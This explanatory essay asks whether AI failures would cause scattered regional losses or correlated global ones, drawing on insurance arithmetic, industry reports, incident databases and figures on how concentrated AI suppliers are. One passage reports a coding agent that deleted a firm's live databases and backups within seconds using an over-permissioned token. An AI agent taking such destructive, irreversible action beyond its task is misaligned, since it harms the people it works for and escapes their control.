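# Would AI harms arrive as many regional disasters or one global event?

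## Why the reach of a disaster matters

The reach of a disaster is the regions, sectors and people it harms. A hurricane is bearable because its reach is limited. It wrecks a stretch of coast and weakens as it moves inland. Rebuilding the houses, power lines and hospitals may take years, but the rest of the country still has working factories, taxpayers, empty hospital beds and electricians who can drive to the coast and start repairs. Insurers can pay the claims because most of their customers live elsewhere, have lost nothing and keep paying premiums.

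Damage from artificial intelligence (AI) may not stay within such limits. Many AI products rest on the same foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular jobs, and a fault in one of them could reach customers in the United States and Japan within the same hour. But companies set up their AI systems differently, under different laws and in different languages, and some let the software act alone while others require a person's approval. Those differences could keep a failure local. Insurers, regulators and civil-protection planners need to judge whether local or widespread failures are more likely, because a plan that relies on help from neighboring regions won't work if those regions have the same problem.

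### Pooling, and what defeats it

Insurance pools risk by having many people each pay a small sum into a fund that compensates the few who suffer a loss. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in a given year. It should expect about ten fires a year. If the fires are independent, meaning that one fire doesn't make another more likely, the count stays close to ten and exceeds twenty only about once in 600 years. The insurer can then cover its claims with a modest reserve and a premium slightly above the average yearly loss per house.

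If all 10,000 houses stood instead on one dry hillside, where either none burns or all do, the long-run average would still be ten a year, but centuries could pass without a loss before every house burned in one night. Correlation, the tendency of losses to occur together, limits how far an insurer can reduce its risk by adding customers. If each policy's yearly loss has a standard deviation of σ, and every pair of policies has a correlation of ρ, then the average loss across n policies has a standard deviation of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). This shrinks towards zero as the insurer adds policies if ρ is zero, but if ρ is even 0.1, it never falls below about a third of σ, however many policies the insurer sells.

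Insurers have long used two methods to manage the risk that one event will damage many insured properties, such as houses on the same hillside. They track accumulation, the total losses that one event could cause across their policies, and sell less insurance where it grows too large. They also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer may cover Florida wind damage, Japanese earthquakes and French car crashes from one fund, pooling regions and kinds of risk much as an ordinary insurer pools houses.

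Insurers relied on both remedies during the California wildfires of January 2025. *Severe Convective Storms Now the Costliest Insured Peril of the 21st Century*, published by the insurance broker Aon in January 2026, puts the economic losses at $58 billion, of which insurers covered $41 billion. No wildfires had ever cost more. The American insurer AIG expected to lose only about $500 million because it had begun cutting its exposure in California a few years earlier, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Aon estimated that the worldwide pool of reinsurance capital still grew by $20 billion in the first half of 2025, to a record $735 billion. If reinsurers had paid all the insured losses from the fires, they would have spent less than 6% of that capital.

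Governments rely on the same arithmetic when they send crews and tax money from intact regions to a damaged one. Both kinds of help depend on losses in distant regions being independent, and losses from wind and fire mostly are.

Distance may offer little protection against AI failures. Si (2026), in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry*, reports an argument by the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the specialist AI insurer Armilla. Property insurers spread their risk across places and industries, but if companies in many places and industries run functionally identical AI systems, failures can strike them together "regardless of geography, industry, or individual risk management practices". Armilla sells AI insurance and gains when buyers worry, but the reasoning holds regardless of who presents it. It still needs evidence that the systems are that similar.

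The usual remedy for accumulation also requires insurers to know where their exposure is concentrated. AIG could retreat from California because an insurer knows the address of every house it covers. With AI, the Washington think tank CSIS reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), insurers cannot see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the safety controls they claim to have exist. An insurer could therefore spend years selling policies that are all exposed to the same model failure without knowing it.

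### Patterns of damage

Most AI losses that have made news in the insurance trade were separate incidents. *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, from Tom's Hardware, describes several. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its customer-service chatbot had invented. The British engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after fraudsters used a digital clone of an executive on a video call. A solar company is suing Google for $110 million over a false statement in an AI-written search summary. None of these losses made the others more likely. Insurers can pool such losses well, even large ones, once they have enough on record to set a price.

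A regional disaster is serious harm confined to one region, so other regions can help repair it. Suppose one electricity company uses an AI system to balance its network, and the system fails in a heatwave, cutting power to hospitals and water pumps across one province. If no other company uses the system in the same way, neighbouring provinces still have electricity and engineers to lend. For an insurer, this kind of AI damage would be very similar to storm damage.

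In a global event, one cause does harm in many regions within hours or days. For example, a provider might release a faulty update to a foundation model, and pharmacies, freight companies and benefit offices on three continents could all get wrong answers on the same morning. Insurers everywhere then receive claims at the same time, and specialists who might help other regions are busy in their own. The provider can withdraw the update everywhere at once, whereas hurricane damage has to be repaired building by building. But restoring the old version does not reverse payments already sent or recover medicines already handed out, so the severity of the event depends a good deal on what happened before the withdrawal.

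A failure can also start in one place and spread. For example, an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as giving answers, could enter false stock figures in one port's records. Suppliers' agents might then read those figures and cancel orders, and factories elsewhere might run out of parts and stop. The problem is local on the first day. Whether it stays local depends on how the organisations are connected and how quickly someone cuts the connections, and a map of the first day's damage shows little about either.

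These four patterns leave out a mixed case, in which one worldwide cause does uneven local damage. Suppose a model that hospitals use everywhere has a flaw. It does almost no harm where pharmacists check each prescription by hand, but elsewhere patients are hurt, and newspapers report separate scandals in Manila, Naples and Recife. An insurer could easily count these as three independent regional disasters. It would then underestimate the chance of thirty at once and assume that regions without reported harm are safe, although their hospitals use the same flawed model.

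For relief planners, however, the mixed case does resemble a hurricane, because the regions that escaped have staff and money to spare. Planners can sensibly count those regions, but anyone setting a price or a reserve has to count causes.

Criminal use of AI could cause losses to build up more slowly. The magazine Actuarial Review quotes Berninger, a security specialist with a background in breaking into organisations' systems, who doubts that language models hit a thousand organisations at once. But Berninger says an attacker who uses a model to go from 10 attacks a week to 100 "could start to look like an aggregation", or an accumulation of losses. Those attacks need not fall on the same day, so an insurer that notices the rise can charge more for it. This argument about criminals' use of language models doesn't address what happens when the victims all depend on the same model.

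### Two routes to simultaneous loss

Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland addressed that dependence in *The AI resilience challenge*, published on 23 November 2026. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the report describes two ways AI losses can strike many organisations.

The first route is concentration, the reliance of many users on the same provider, model or infrastructure. A breakdown at the shared supplier stops them all. Buying from several vendors may not prevent this. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains that separate applications can depend on the same model or cloud service. Its example of shared dependence is the 2024 IT outage, which did not involve AI.

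The second route needs no common supplier. AI systems from different makers may all make the same mistake, while each appears to be running normally, because they learned from similar data or share a design or a way of reaching decisions. Zurich and St. Gallen reserve the word "correlation" for this route, but both routes produce correlated losses in the statistical sense, and the formula for the hillside applies to both.

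The practical difference is when people notice the harm. They notice an outage within minutes, but Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) points out that a shared error of judgement may come to light only when complaints, claims or lawsuits pile up at several companies. Suppose that lenders in twenty countries use different AI systems that all underestimate the risk of the same kind of loan. The harm would be as widespread as in any global event but would take years to surface, and insurers would renew the lenders' policies in the meantime. That may be worse than an outage for an insurer, but a civil-protection planner would hardly consider it an emergency.

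Neither route fully covers a failure that starts in one port and spreads, which can happen whenever one organisation acts on another's output. The report approaches this danger through AI agents. According to Business Quarter, it distinguishes systems that produce information for a person to review from systems that may start transactions or change business records, whose errors can spread further than a bad recommendation would.

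From this material the researchers built a framework of four risk zones, which depend on how well people understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread:

| Zone | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| 1 | Limited losses with understandable causes, which existing insurance can in principle cover |
| 2 | Risks with identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once |
| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, where responsibility or the path to a decision is unclear |
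| 4 | Systemic risks whose causes and scale hardly anyone can determine in advance |

Air Canada's chatbot belongs in zone 1, and the failure of a known cloud provider in zone 2. A risk can change zones as more companies adopt AI, as controls improve, or as users get better at recovering. In its earlier paper *How do we navigate a safe AI transformation*, Zurich arranged risks in a similar way, from those that private insurers can absorb, through those that need public partnership, to those beyond commercial insurance. It expected the boundaries to shift as data improved. The zones don't account for geography separately, because they are based on how well a risk is understood and how widely it spreads among companies. A blackout in one province could be in zone 1 or zone 2 depending on how many firms it hit, even though neighbouring provinces could help in either case.

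The evidence behind the framework consists of interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists, which the St. Gallen researchers conducted between July and September 2026. Interviews are a good way to find out how a failure might happen, because people who handle claims and write contracts know about dependencies that appear in no public dataset. Interviews can also reveal what insurers are unable to see. But they cannot show how often different AI systems fail together, or what it costs when they do. Business Quarter makes clear that the study did not set out to measure either, and Netzwoche notes that the four zones come without probabilities of failure.

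Nearly three-quarters of the interviewees work for one insurer, Zurich, and colleagues who attend the same meetings and read the same internal papers tend to share opinions. The fifty interviews therefore provide much less evidence than fifty independent judgements would. Zurich also has a stake in where people draw the line between losses that private insurers should cover and losses that call for public money. For both reasons, agreement among the interviewees is weak evidence of how likely either route is. This doesn't make the routes themselves doubtful, since anyone can follow the reasoning.

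### How many losses at once

According to Tom's Hardware, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the insurance industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's misfiring AI agent, but not a failure further up the supply chain that produced a thousand losses at once. The software firm Modulos quotes him as saying "a 1,000 or 10,000 losses". Both accounts give the same figures for the single loss and quote him describing the danger as "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

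The first half of the remark is easy to believe, given that AIG alone expected to lose about $500 million in the California fires. The second half depends on how large each of the thousand losses would be, which neither account includes. If each were $400 million to $500 million, the total would be $400 billion to $500 billion, more than half the reinsurance capital that Aon counted in mid-2025. That capital also has to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. If each were about $25 million, the size of Arup's loss, the total would be about $25 billion, less than insurers paid for the fires.

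Ten thousand losses would be serious even at the smaller amount. Ten thousand losses the size of Arup's would cost $250 billion, a third of the pool, and ten thousand losses of $400 million would cost more than five times the pool. At least for losses of Arup's size, then, insurers would face a bad year under one report of what Kalinich said and a ruinous one under the other. CSIS settles on "thousands of correlated losses" from a single model failure and likens them to terrorism or a pandemic, risks for which CSIS thinks ordinary reinsurance pooling breaks down. That comparison fits if the losses are both numerous and large, since a thousand small claims on one morning would put little strain on an insurer's capital.

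## Sorting AI harms by how far they reach

How many losses one failure can cause depends largely on the kind of failure. Fraudsters who forge a video call have to pick a victim, while a bad update to a foundation model goes to all of the provider's customers. In *AI Catastrophe Risk* (2026), Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, a company that models cyber catastrophes for insurers, sorted AI losses into six families by what goes wrong and gave real cases for each.

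They wanted to help insurers work out which policies would have to pay, and they discuss reach mainly for criminal attacks and supply-chain failures, so most of the last column below is inferred from how each kind of harm comes about.

| Family | What goes wrong | Case | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a developer built the model breaks the law | Authors sued Anthropic for training its model Claude on pirated books and won a $1.5 billion settlement | One defendant, or every company with the same practice in one legal system |
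| Output generation failure | The AI gives a person bad information, and the person acts on it | Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a A$440,000 government report with invented citations | One client or project |
| Automated decision failure | The AI itself makes a harmful decision | A lawsuit accuses the health insurer UnitedHealth of wrongly denying care on the advice of an algorithm | The customers of the company that uses the system |
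| AI physical perils | A decision causes injury or damage | A Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, and Cruise paid $8–12 million | One street, or at worst one fleet |
| Adversarial exploitation | Criminals use AI against people or machines | Fraudsters robbed Arup with a forged video call | One company for a tailored fraud, many for an automated attack |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model or service beneath other products fails or disappears | Anthropic withdrew a new model for some weeks in 2026 under government pressure | Potentially every user of the model |

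The last case is the only one in which customers in many places lost something at the same time. The other five are good evidence that AI damage will be patchy, though they stayed small for different reasons.

The Arup fraud took work that was specific to Arup. The criminals gathered public footage of its executives, cloned their faces and voices, and staged a video conference in which every participant except one employee was fake. That employee then made 15 transfers worth about $25.6 million. The criminals would have had to clone different people to rob a second company the same way. AI makes this preparation less work, so there may be many more such frauds, but each still succeeds or fails independently of the others.

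The harm from the Cruise accident was even more limited, because a car can only hit someone on the street where it is driving. Part of Cruise's liability came from an attempted cover-up. Cars in a fleet share software, so they may all have the same defect. But unless an update or an attack triggers that defect across the fleet, a thousand cars would have to meet the same rare situation on one day to cause a thousand injuries.

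Legal losses tend to stay within one legal system. Anthropic's settlement was by far the largest payment in the table, but it didn't oblige any other company to pay. A court ruling, however, could expose many companies at once to claims over something they had all been doing. Romanosky and Robinson of the research organisation RAND call such a ruling a "legal shock", according to Hinton (2026) in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. A ruling in the United States wouldn't bind a court in Japan, so an insurer with customers in both countries would still get some benefit from pooling their risks.

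Automated attacks are harder to classify by reach. In January and February 2026, a criminal used AI tools to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which companies use to guard their networks, in at least 55 countries. Few crimes spread wider, but this one hit an average of only about eleven devices per country. The AI helped the criminal find devices with exposed management ports, weak passwords and no second login step. Laux and colleagues note that the attack exploited no flaw in the product itself. A company with the same device and a better password could have escaped, even if the company next door was hit.

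Most of the AI threats that insurers worry about are limited in this way. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 of them with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which are clauses that remove a named cause of loss from cover. They classified only one threat, reliance on a few foundation models, under systemic accumulation. The count doesn't measure how large each threat is, and this threat is the one they regard as a genuinely new problem for insurers.

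### What keeps harm local

A faulty AI system does direct harm only where people use it, and use is uneven. The Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, surveyed businesses about their interest in insuring AI risks. Interest was highest in the United States and China, which lead in generative AI, followed by Britain, then Japan, Germany and France. It was also strongest among medium-to-large companies and in technology and finance. Interest in insurance is an indirect measure of use, but the Association found that it mirrored adoption across these countries.

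Simply counting users would suggest much less variation. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, cites a McKinsey figure that 88% of organisations report regular AI use. But an office where staff draft emails with a chatbot and a supermarket chain whose software orders the stock both count as users. A fault in the model would embarrass the office, but it could empty the supermarket's shelves. An outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, as Laux and colleagues point out, but it can't easily show what the company uses it for.

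Language, product launches and law divide users further. A model may give dangerous advice in Portuguese and sound advice in Polish because its developers trained and tested it on different material in each language. A provider may have launched a payment feature in California but not yet in Germany. EU data-protection law limits fully automated decisions about people, so a bank in Lyon may have to keep a person in a process that a bank elsewhere runs without one.

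*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines a mismatch between AI harms that cross borders and liability rules that remain national. A victim in one country may have no practical claim against a company in another, even when everyone agrees on what went wrong.

How a company connects AI to its own systems can matter more than which AI it buys. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes a coding agent that took nine seconds to delete the live databases of the software firm PocketOS in April 2026. The backups were lost too, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used an access token with too many permissions. Another company could have run the same agent on the same day and lost nothing if its token hadn't allowed deletion or it had kept a recent backup out of the agent's reach.

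People who review an AI system's work can also stop a mistake, though some of these checks are weaker than they look. Deloitte delivered its report with fabricated citations, invented experts and a made-up legal quotation, all of which a reader could have looked up. The Arup employee, who was also a human check, was suspicious of the first email but dropped his doubts when he saw and heard people he recognized as colleagues on the call.

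Software can cause physical damage only where it has equipment to act through. It can spoil a store of vaccines, for example, only if it controls the refrigerators. In Chakan, India, in 2021, a sensor problem caused a factory robot to fall on a worker, who later died. That accident couldn't happen in a workshop without robots, whatever software it ran.

Companies also differ in how well they cope with failures. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, describes a claim that the German insurer Allianz handled after an outage stopped a large retailer's supply-chain platform. AI didn't cause the outage, but the retailer used AI on that platform for forecasting, stock control and warehouse work. Its distribution centres went back to paper, staff picked the wrong products, and deliveries ran late. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims,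 attributes more of the loss to dependence on AI than to the outage. A competitor that had practised working on paper might have lost far less in the same outage.

### What the incident records contain

The public record so far looks like a list of separate accidents. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) counted 179 reported AI incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to Hinton's account of Allianz's November 2026 claims report. The 2025 count is two and a half times the 2023 count, but few of the incidents resemble a disaster. Romanosky and Robinson examined 713 public incidents involving generative AI and found that 599 were misinformation or deepfakes, according to Hinton's article on the RAND study. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI, 150 concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models.

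Small, unconnected losses can still add up. The FBI put Americans' 2025 losses from AI-related cybercrime at $893 million, spread across many separate crimes. That is about a fiftieth of what insurers paid for the California wildfires in January of that year.

AI is even less visible in insurers' claims, where it isn't among the top twenty causes of loss. Yet businesses ranked it second among their risks for 2026, up from tenth a year earlier, in the survey that Allianz's *AI Risk* cites. Allianz already has AI claims worth millions of euros, and it thinks a single truck crash, or one lawsuit over a company's exaggerated statements about its AI, could cost the industry about $100 million.

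Allianz warns against taking comfort from the low number of claims, because losses have historically lagged behind adoption. AI losses will probably lag too, because a company has to install a system and rely on it long enough to let the old procedure lapse before a failure becomes expensive. Lawyers may then spend years arguing over who should pay.

The low numbers also depend on how insurers label their claims. Resilience's *AI is reshaping cyber risk* (2026) covers one cyber insurer's claims and finds no losses in the first half of 2026 from attacks specific to AI, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Over the same months, 85.3% of the insurer's losses came from people who believed a fraudulent voice, message or request, up from 17.7% two years earlier, according to Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving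 Cyber Losses* (2026). Resilience thinks AI has made such deception much more convincing. If that is right, AI contributed to many of the losses that the insurer recorded as human error.

In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI. We can't tell from the survey or the claims data how many of those losses had a common cause.

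### What the records miss

Incident databases consist mostly of news stories. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combines three of them into a collection of 9,705 articles, which covers what companies, courts, regulators and journalists made public. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, cautions that its three source databases rely mostly on English-language reports and probably miss incidents in regions that get little coverage. The databases also contain few slow harms, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, because these rarely attract reports the way sudden and alarming events do.

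Other losses never become public. Laux and colleagues mention that confidential settlements hide most of the recent accidents with industrial robots. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes pooling public reports of incidents and near misses with private data from policyholders and claims, which could reveal some of these losses.

These gaps bias the record in different directions. If a faulty product harms people in Ohio, Senegal and Vietnam but only American newspapers report it, the database records a worldwide failure as a local one. Slow errors that many systems share are especially likely to be missing. But private settlements mostly concern single accidents, so adding them would make the recorded harms look even more local.

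Incident counts also don't show whether the entries come from unrelated faults or from one fault repeated in many places. One platform can generate many entries, and databases may list related events separately, so *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* advises readers to treat its counts as numbers of reports, not of distinct failures.

Researchers can't easily check the geography either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four general collections of AI incidents and lists geographic information for only one, the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The MIT project rates incidents by severity, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes its ratings for 1,498 incidents across ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and privacy damage. The ratings are ordinal, which means a four is worse than a two but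 not necessarily twice as bad, so researchers can't add them up to get a total loss.

Companies' securities disclosures are a possible alternative to news stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with these disclosures and found that the share missing from them fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But eight companies and other AI actors account for 87% of the incidents that appear, so an insurer could learn a good deal about those eight from the filings but very little about a local organization such as a hospital in Naples.

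### Four quiet years

Journalists could hardly miss an AI disaster that struck many countries within days, so the absence of one from the records is evidence that such events don't happen every few months. It is much weaker evidence against events that might happen once in ten or fifty years.

Suppose a global event has the same chance, p, of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of none in n years is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Widespread use of generative AI began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, about four years ago. If p were one in ten, four years would pass without a global event about 66% of the time, and if p were one in four, this would still happen 32% of the time. It would take 59 years without one to rule out a yearly chance of one in twenty with 95% confidence.

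In reality p hasn't stayed the same. Companies gave AI far less to do in 2023 than they do now, so a quiet 2023 is poor evidence about 2027. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) similarly concludes that past data on AI harms is a weak basis for modelling the most important future risks. The technology changes quickly and spreads widely, and nobody collects the data in a standard form.

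Rare events can also make up most of the average loss. If 450 incidents a year cost $1 million each, they would cost $450 million a year in total. A 1% yearly chance of one $100 billion event would add an average of $1 billion a year, but there is a 96% chance that no such event would appear in a four-year record. An insurer that set its premiums from such a record would charge less than a third of the true average cost.

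The same arithmetic applies to any disaster that hasn't happened yet, so it gives no reason to expect this one. But because the absence of such a disaster so far is weak evidence, the case for patchy damage has to rest mostly on the barriers that keep harm local.

### One fault in two regions

Most of those barriers limit damage in particular places without making the causes independent. Suppose a company builds a temperature controller on a foundation model and sells it in two regions, each with 100 refrigerated food warehouses. In the north, 80 warehouses use the controller, and 72 of those let it change temperatures without human approval. In the south, 10 warehouses use it, and a manager approves each change at 9 of them.

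One night an update causes the model to confuse Fahrenheit with Celsius, and it tries to warm every warehouse it controls. If the managers all catch the mistake, the north loses the stock in 72 warehouses and the south in one. The damage in each region is N × u × a, where N is the number of warehouses, u is the share that use the controller, and a is the share of users that let it act alone. That is 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 for the north and 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 for the south.

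This looks like a regional disaster in the north, although both regions had the fault. An insurer that looked only at the losses might decide that southern warehouses were 72 times safer and offer them cheap cover. If the south then automated as heavily as the north, a second such fault would spoil the stock in 144 warehouses, and neither region could help the other.

Low adoption and human checks can therefore disappear as companies make ordinary business decisions that are sensible for each of them. Some barriers are sturdier because the cause of the harm is absent elsewhere. If the south used a controller built on a different model, or a version without the faulty update, this mistake wouldn't exist there. The cause of the Arup fraud was also absent elsewhere, because the executives forged for that call were all Arup's.

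The case for uneven damage therefore remains strong for tailored fraud, bad documents and most physical accidents. It is much weaker for faults in a widely used model, where damage would vary mainly with how much each region has automated. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* drew on interviews with Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Most of them presumably don't depend on Claude for anything vital, so these figures are evidence of how widely a single fault could reach, but they don't measure how much harm it would do.

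### Less exposed, slower to recover

Poorer regions probably let AI control less machinery and fewer payments, which would reduce their losses on the day of a failure. But they may also have fewer engineers, less spare equipment and less insurance, which would slow their recovery. Suppose a rich region loses 72 warehouses for three days each, and a poor region loses ten for thirty days each. The poor region loses more storage in total, at 300 warehouse-days compared with 216.

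Low average use can also hide a few places where AI does critical work. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office uses Claude to prepare situation reports on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A report that used to take up to a day now takes less than an hour. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the aid organisation International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which flagged a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

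These are benefits, as Anthropic says, but they also mean that a fault in one American company's model could affect outbreak work in countries where AI adoption is very low. If Claude stopped working, the Ebola team could presumably go back to spending a day on each report, as long as it still had the staff. A dashboard that wrongly showed no pneumonia could cause a longer delay, because the clinics would first have to discover the error.

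## Finding out who depends on the same provider

The Fahrenheit fault reached both warehouse regions because one company sold the same controller in each. An insurer could discover this by asking every warehouse what it had bought. But products from different makers can share a model or a data centre without their buyers knowing. To find where losses could accumulate, someone has to trace each product back through its suppliers and identify the ones that several products have in common.

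### The layers beneath an AI product

Laux and colleagues break the supply chain into layers, starting with the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Chip factories use these machines to make processors, and cloud companies install the processors in data centres, where developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their foundation models. Many customers reach those models through an access platform such as Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which offers several through one account. Programmers connect a model to documents and tools with ready-made code from a software framework such as LangChain. The customer usually sees only the finished application.

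Researchers count different things at different layers. *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports the research firm TrendForce's estimates of foundry revenue. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Synergy Research Group's figures for cloud spending. The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips. For foundation models, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses records from the corporate-card company Ramp to count the American businesses that pay each developer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) does the same for access platforms. The Decoder describes a survey of 100 executives at large companies by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

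| Layer | Latest figures | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making equipment | ASML is the only seller of the machines for the most advanced chips | Sellers |
| Chip factories | TSMC 72.5% | Foundry revenue, second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan) |
| AI chips | Nvidia, more than half | Computing power of installed AI chips (Epoch AI) |
| Cloud data centres | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Worldwide spending, third quarter of 2026 (Haranas) |
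| Foundation models | Anthropic 44.8%, OpenAI 40.6%, SpaceXAI 6.3% | US businesses on Ramp that paid each developer, October 2026 (Kharazian) |
| Access platforms | 6.4% use a platform that offers many developers' models | AI-buying businesses on Ramp, August 2026 (Ramp) |
| Software frameworks | No sales to compare, since the main ones are free | – |
| Finished applications | Microsoft leads | Survey of large companies (The Decoder) |

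TSMC has the largest share in the table, and it makes most of its chips in Taiwan. About 88% of the chip factories there are in zones of extreme earthquake risk, according to Swiss Re's *More correlated and concentrated insurance risks*. An earthquake there wouldn't stop the chips already in data centres, but AI companies everywhere might wait months for new ones. That would be expensive, but it wouldn't be a global event in the sense of harm within hours or days. A bad update to CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to run Nvidia's chips, could do damage much sooner. Laux and colleagues think the layers closest to customers are the most likely to produce an accumulation of losses.

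Companies that use different chip designers may still depend on the same factory. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of the AI chips it designs itself. But custom chips and graphics processors like Nvidia's together keep TSMC's advanced production lines full, according to 蘇 (2026), in *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*.

The cloud figures cover ordinary websites and storage as well as AI, which helps explain why Amazon comes first in cloud spending while Google comes first in AI computing power. The three largest providers took 61% of cloud spending, almost the same as the 62% they had a year earlier, although the market grew by 55%. Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in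 early 2024.

### Why the model shares disagree

Anthropic leads OpenAI in Ramp's count of paying businesses, but OpenAI took about 56% of model spending in the Andreessen Horowitz survey from around the end of 2025. In mid-2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed companies about their AI use in live products and found that Anthropic had the largest share at 32%, followed by OpenAI at 25% and Google at 20%. Each investment firm has a stake in the company its survey ranked first, which could explain the different results, but so could the different questions. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) counted more than 800 million people using ChatGPT every week.

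Counting requests would give yet another result. In Ramp's late-summer data, the most advanced models handled about 45% of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. They accounted for 69.5% of spending in October because their tokens cost more. Spending shares therefore exaggerate reliance on expensive models. They also mostly reflect a few heavy users, since 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of those businesses are in technology, finance and technical services.

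A count of businesses is more useful to an insurer that wants to know how many customers might claim at once. Ramp's count also has limits. It covers more than 85,000 American businesses and treats any payment during the month as adoption (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), so, like the McKinsey figure of 88%, it doesn't distinguish light users from heavy ones.

In the Ramp figures, 56.8% of the businesses paid for AI in October, but the shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%. So at least 28.6% paid both, which is about half of the businesses that bought AI. An insurer that treated Anthropic customers and OpenAI customers as separate pools would count many of the same firms twice.

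Any such map also goes out of date quickly. In January 2026, 19.5% of Ramp's business customers paid Anthropic and 35.9% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). By April, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, VentureBeat (2026) reported. If an insurer's customers resembled Ramp's, their exposure to Anthropic would have more than doubled during a one-year policy written in January.

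Regulators also need to measure dependence, but European law uses proxies for it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that this threshold could miss a smaller model built deep into critical infrastructure while catching a huge one that few institutions rely on. The EU's law on large online platforms instead sets its threshold at 45 million monthly users in the Union. User counts come closer to measuring reach, but they would still miss a model with three customers if those customers ran the electricity grid.

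### One model behind three vendors

Menlo Ventures (2025) counted at least 50 AI products with more than $100 million each in annual revenue. Many of these products pass their hardest work to a model from one of a few developers, so buyers who choose different products may still depend on the same developer.

Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts patient notes, a bank buys software that checks loan files, and a retailer buys software that orders stock. The three vendors are unrelated, but their products all use the same foundation model. In any year, each vendor has a 2% chance of a serious failure of its own, and the model has a 1% chance of a fault that disables all three products. Each customer therefore has about a 3% chance of serious trouble that year. An insurer with good claims records might estimate that 3% correctly for each customer.

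The insurer would go wrong when it combined the three risks. If they were independent, the probability of all three customers failing in the same year would be about 0.03³, or roughly one in 38,000 using the unrounded figure. The shared model raises that to at least one in 100. The insurer couldn't see the difference in any single customer's record, and the three policies would look well spread because the customers are in different industries. Hacker and colleagues describe the same mechanism with biased answers instead of a breakdown, where one model beneath hundreds of applications could distort hiring, lending and content moderation together.

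To find the shared provider, the insurer has to go through the vendors. The hospital's contract may name only the company that sold the software. But under EU data-protection law, that vendor needs the hospital's authorisation before it passes patient data to another company, so a European hospital may already have the model developer's name in its files. The bank and the retailer can ask their vendors which model they use, which cloud runs it, and what happens if either is unavailable. The insurer can then compare the three sets of answers to see which model all three organisations depend on.

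The insurer then needs to know what each customer would lose. During an outage, the hospital's doctors could type their own notes and the bank could approve loans a day late, but the retailer might have nobody left who knows how to order stock. If the model gave wrong answers instead, the hospital could lose the most, because a wrong dose in a patient's notes can do harm before anyone notices it.

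An outside scan can't supply this information. These scans examine what a company exposes to the internet, such as its web addresses and the services they connect to. A scan might show that the bank uses Claude, but not what for, because encryption hides what the bank sends, and a request to tidy up a newsletter can go to the same address as a request to check a loan. A scan of the hospital may find no sign of the model if a vendor calls it from the vendor's own servers.

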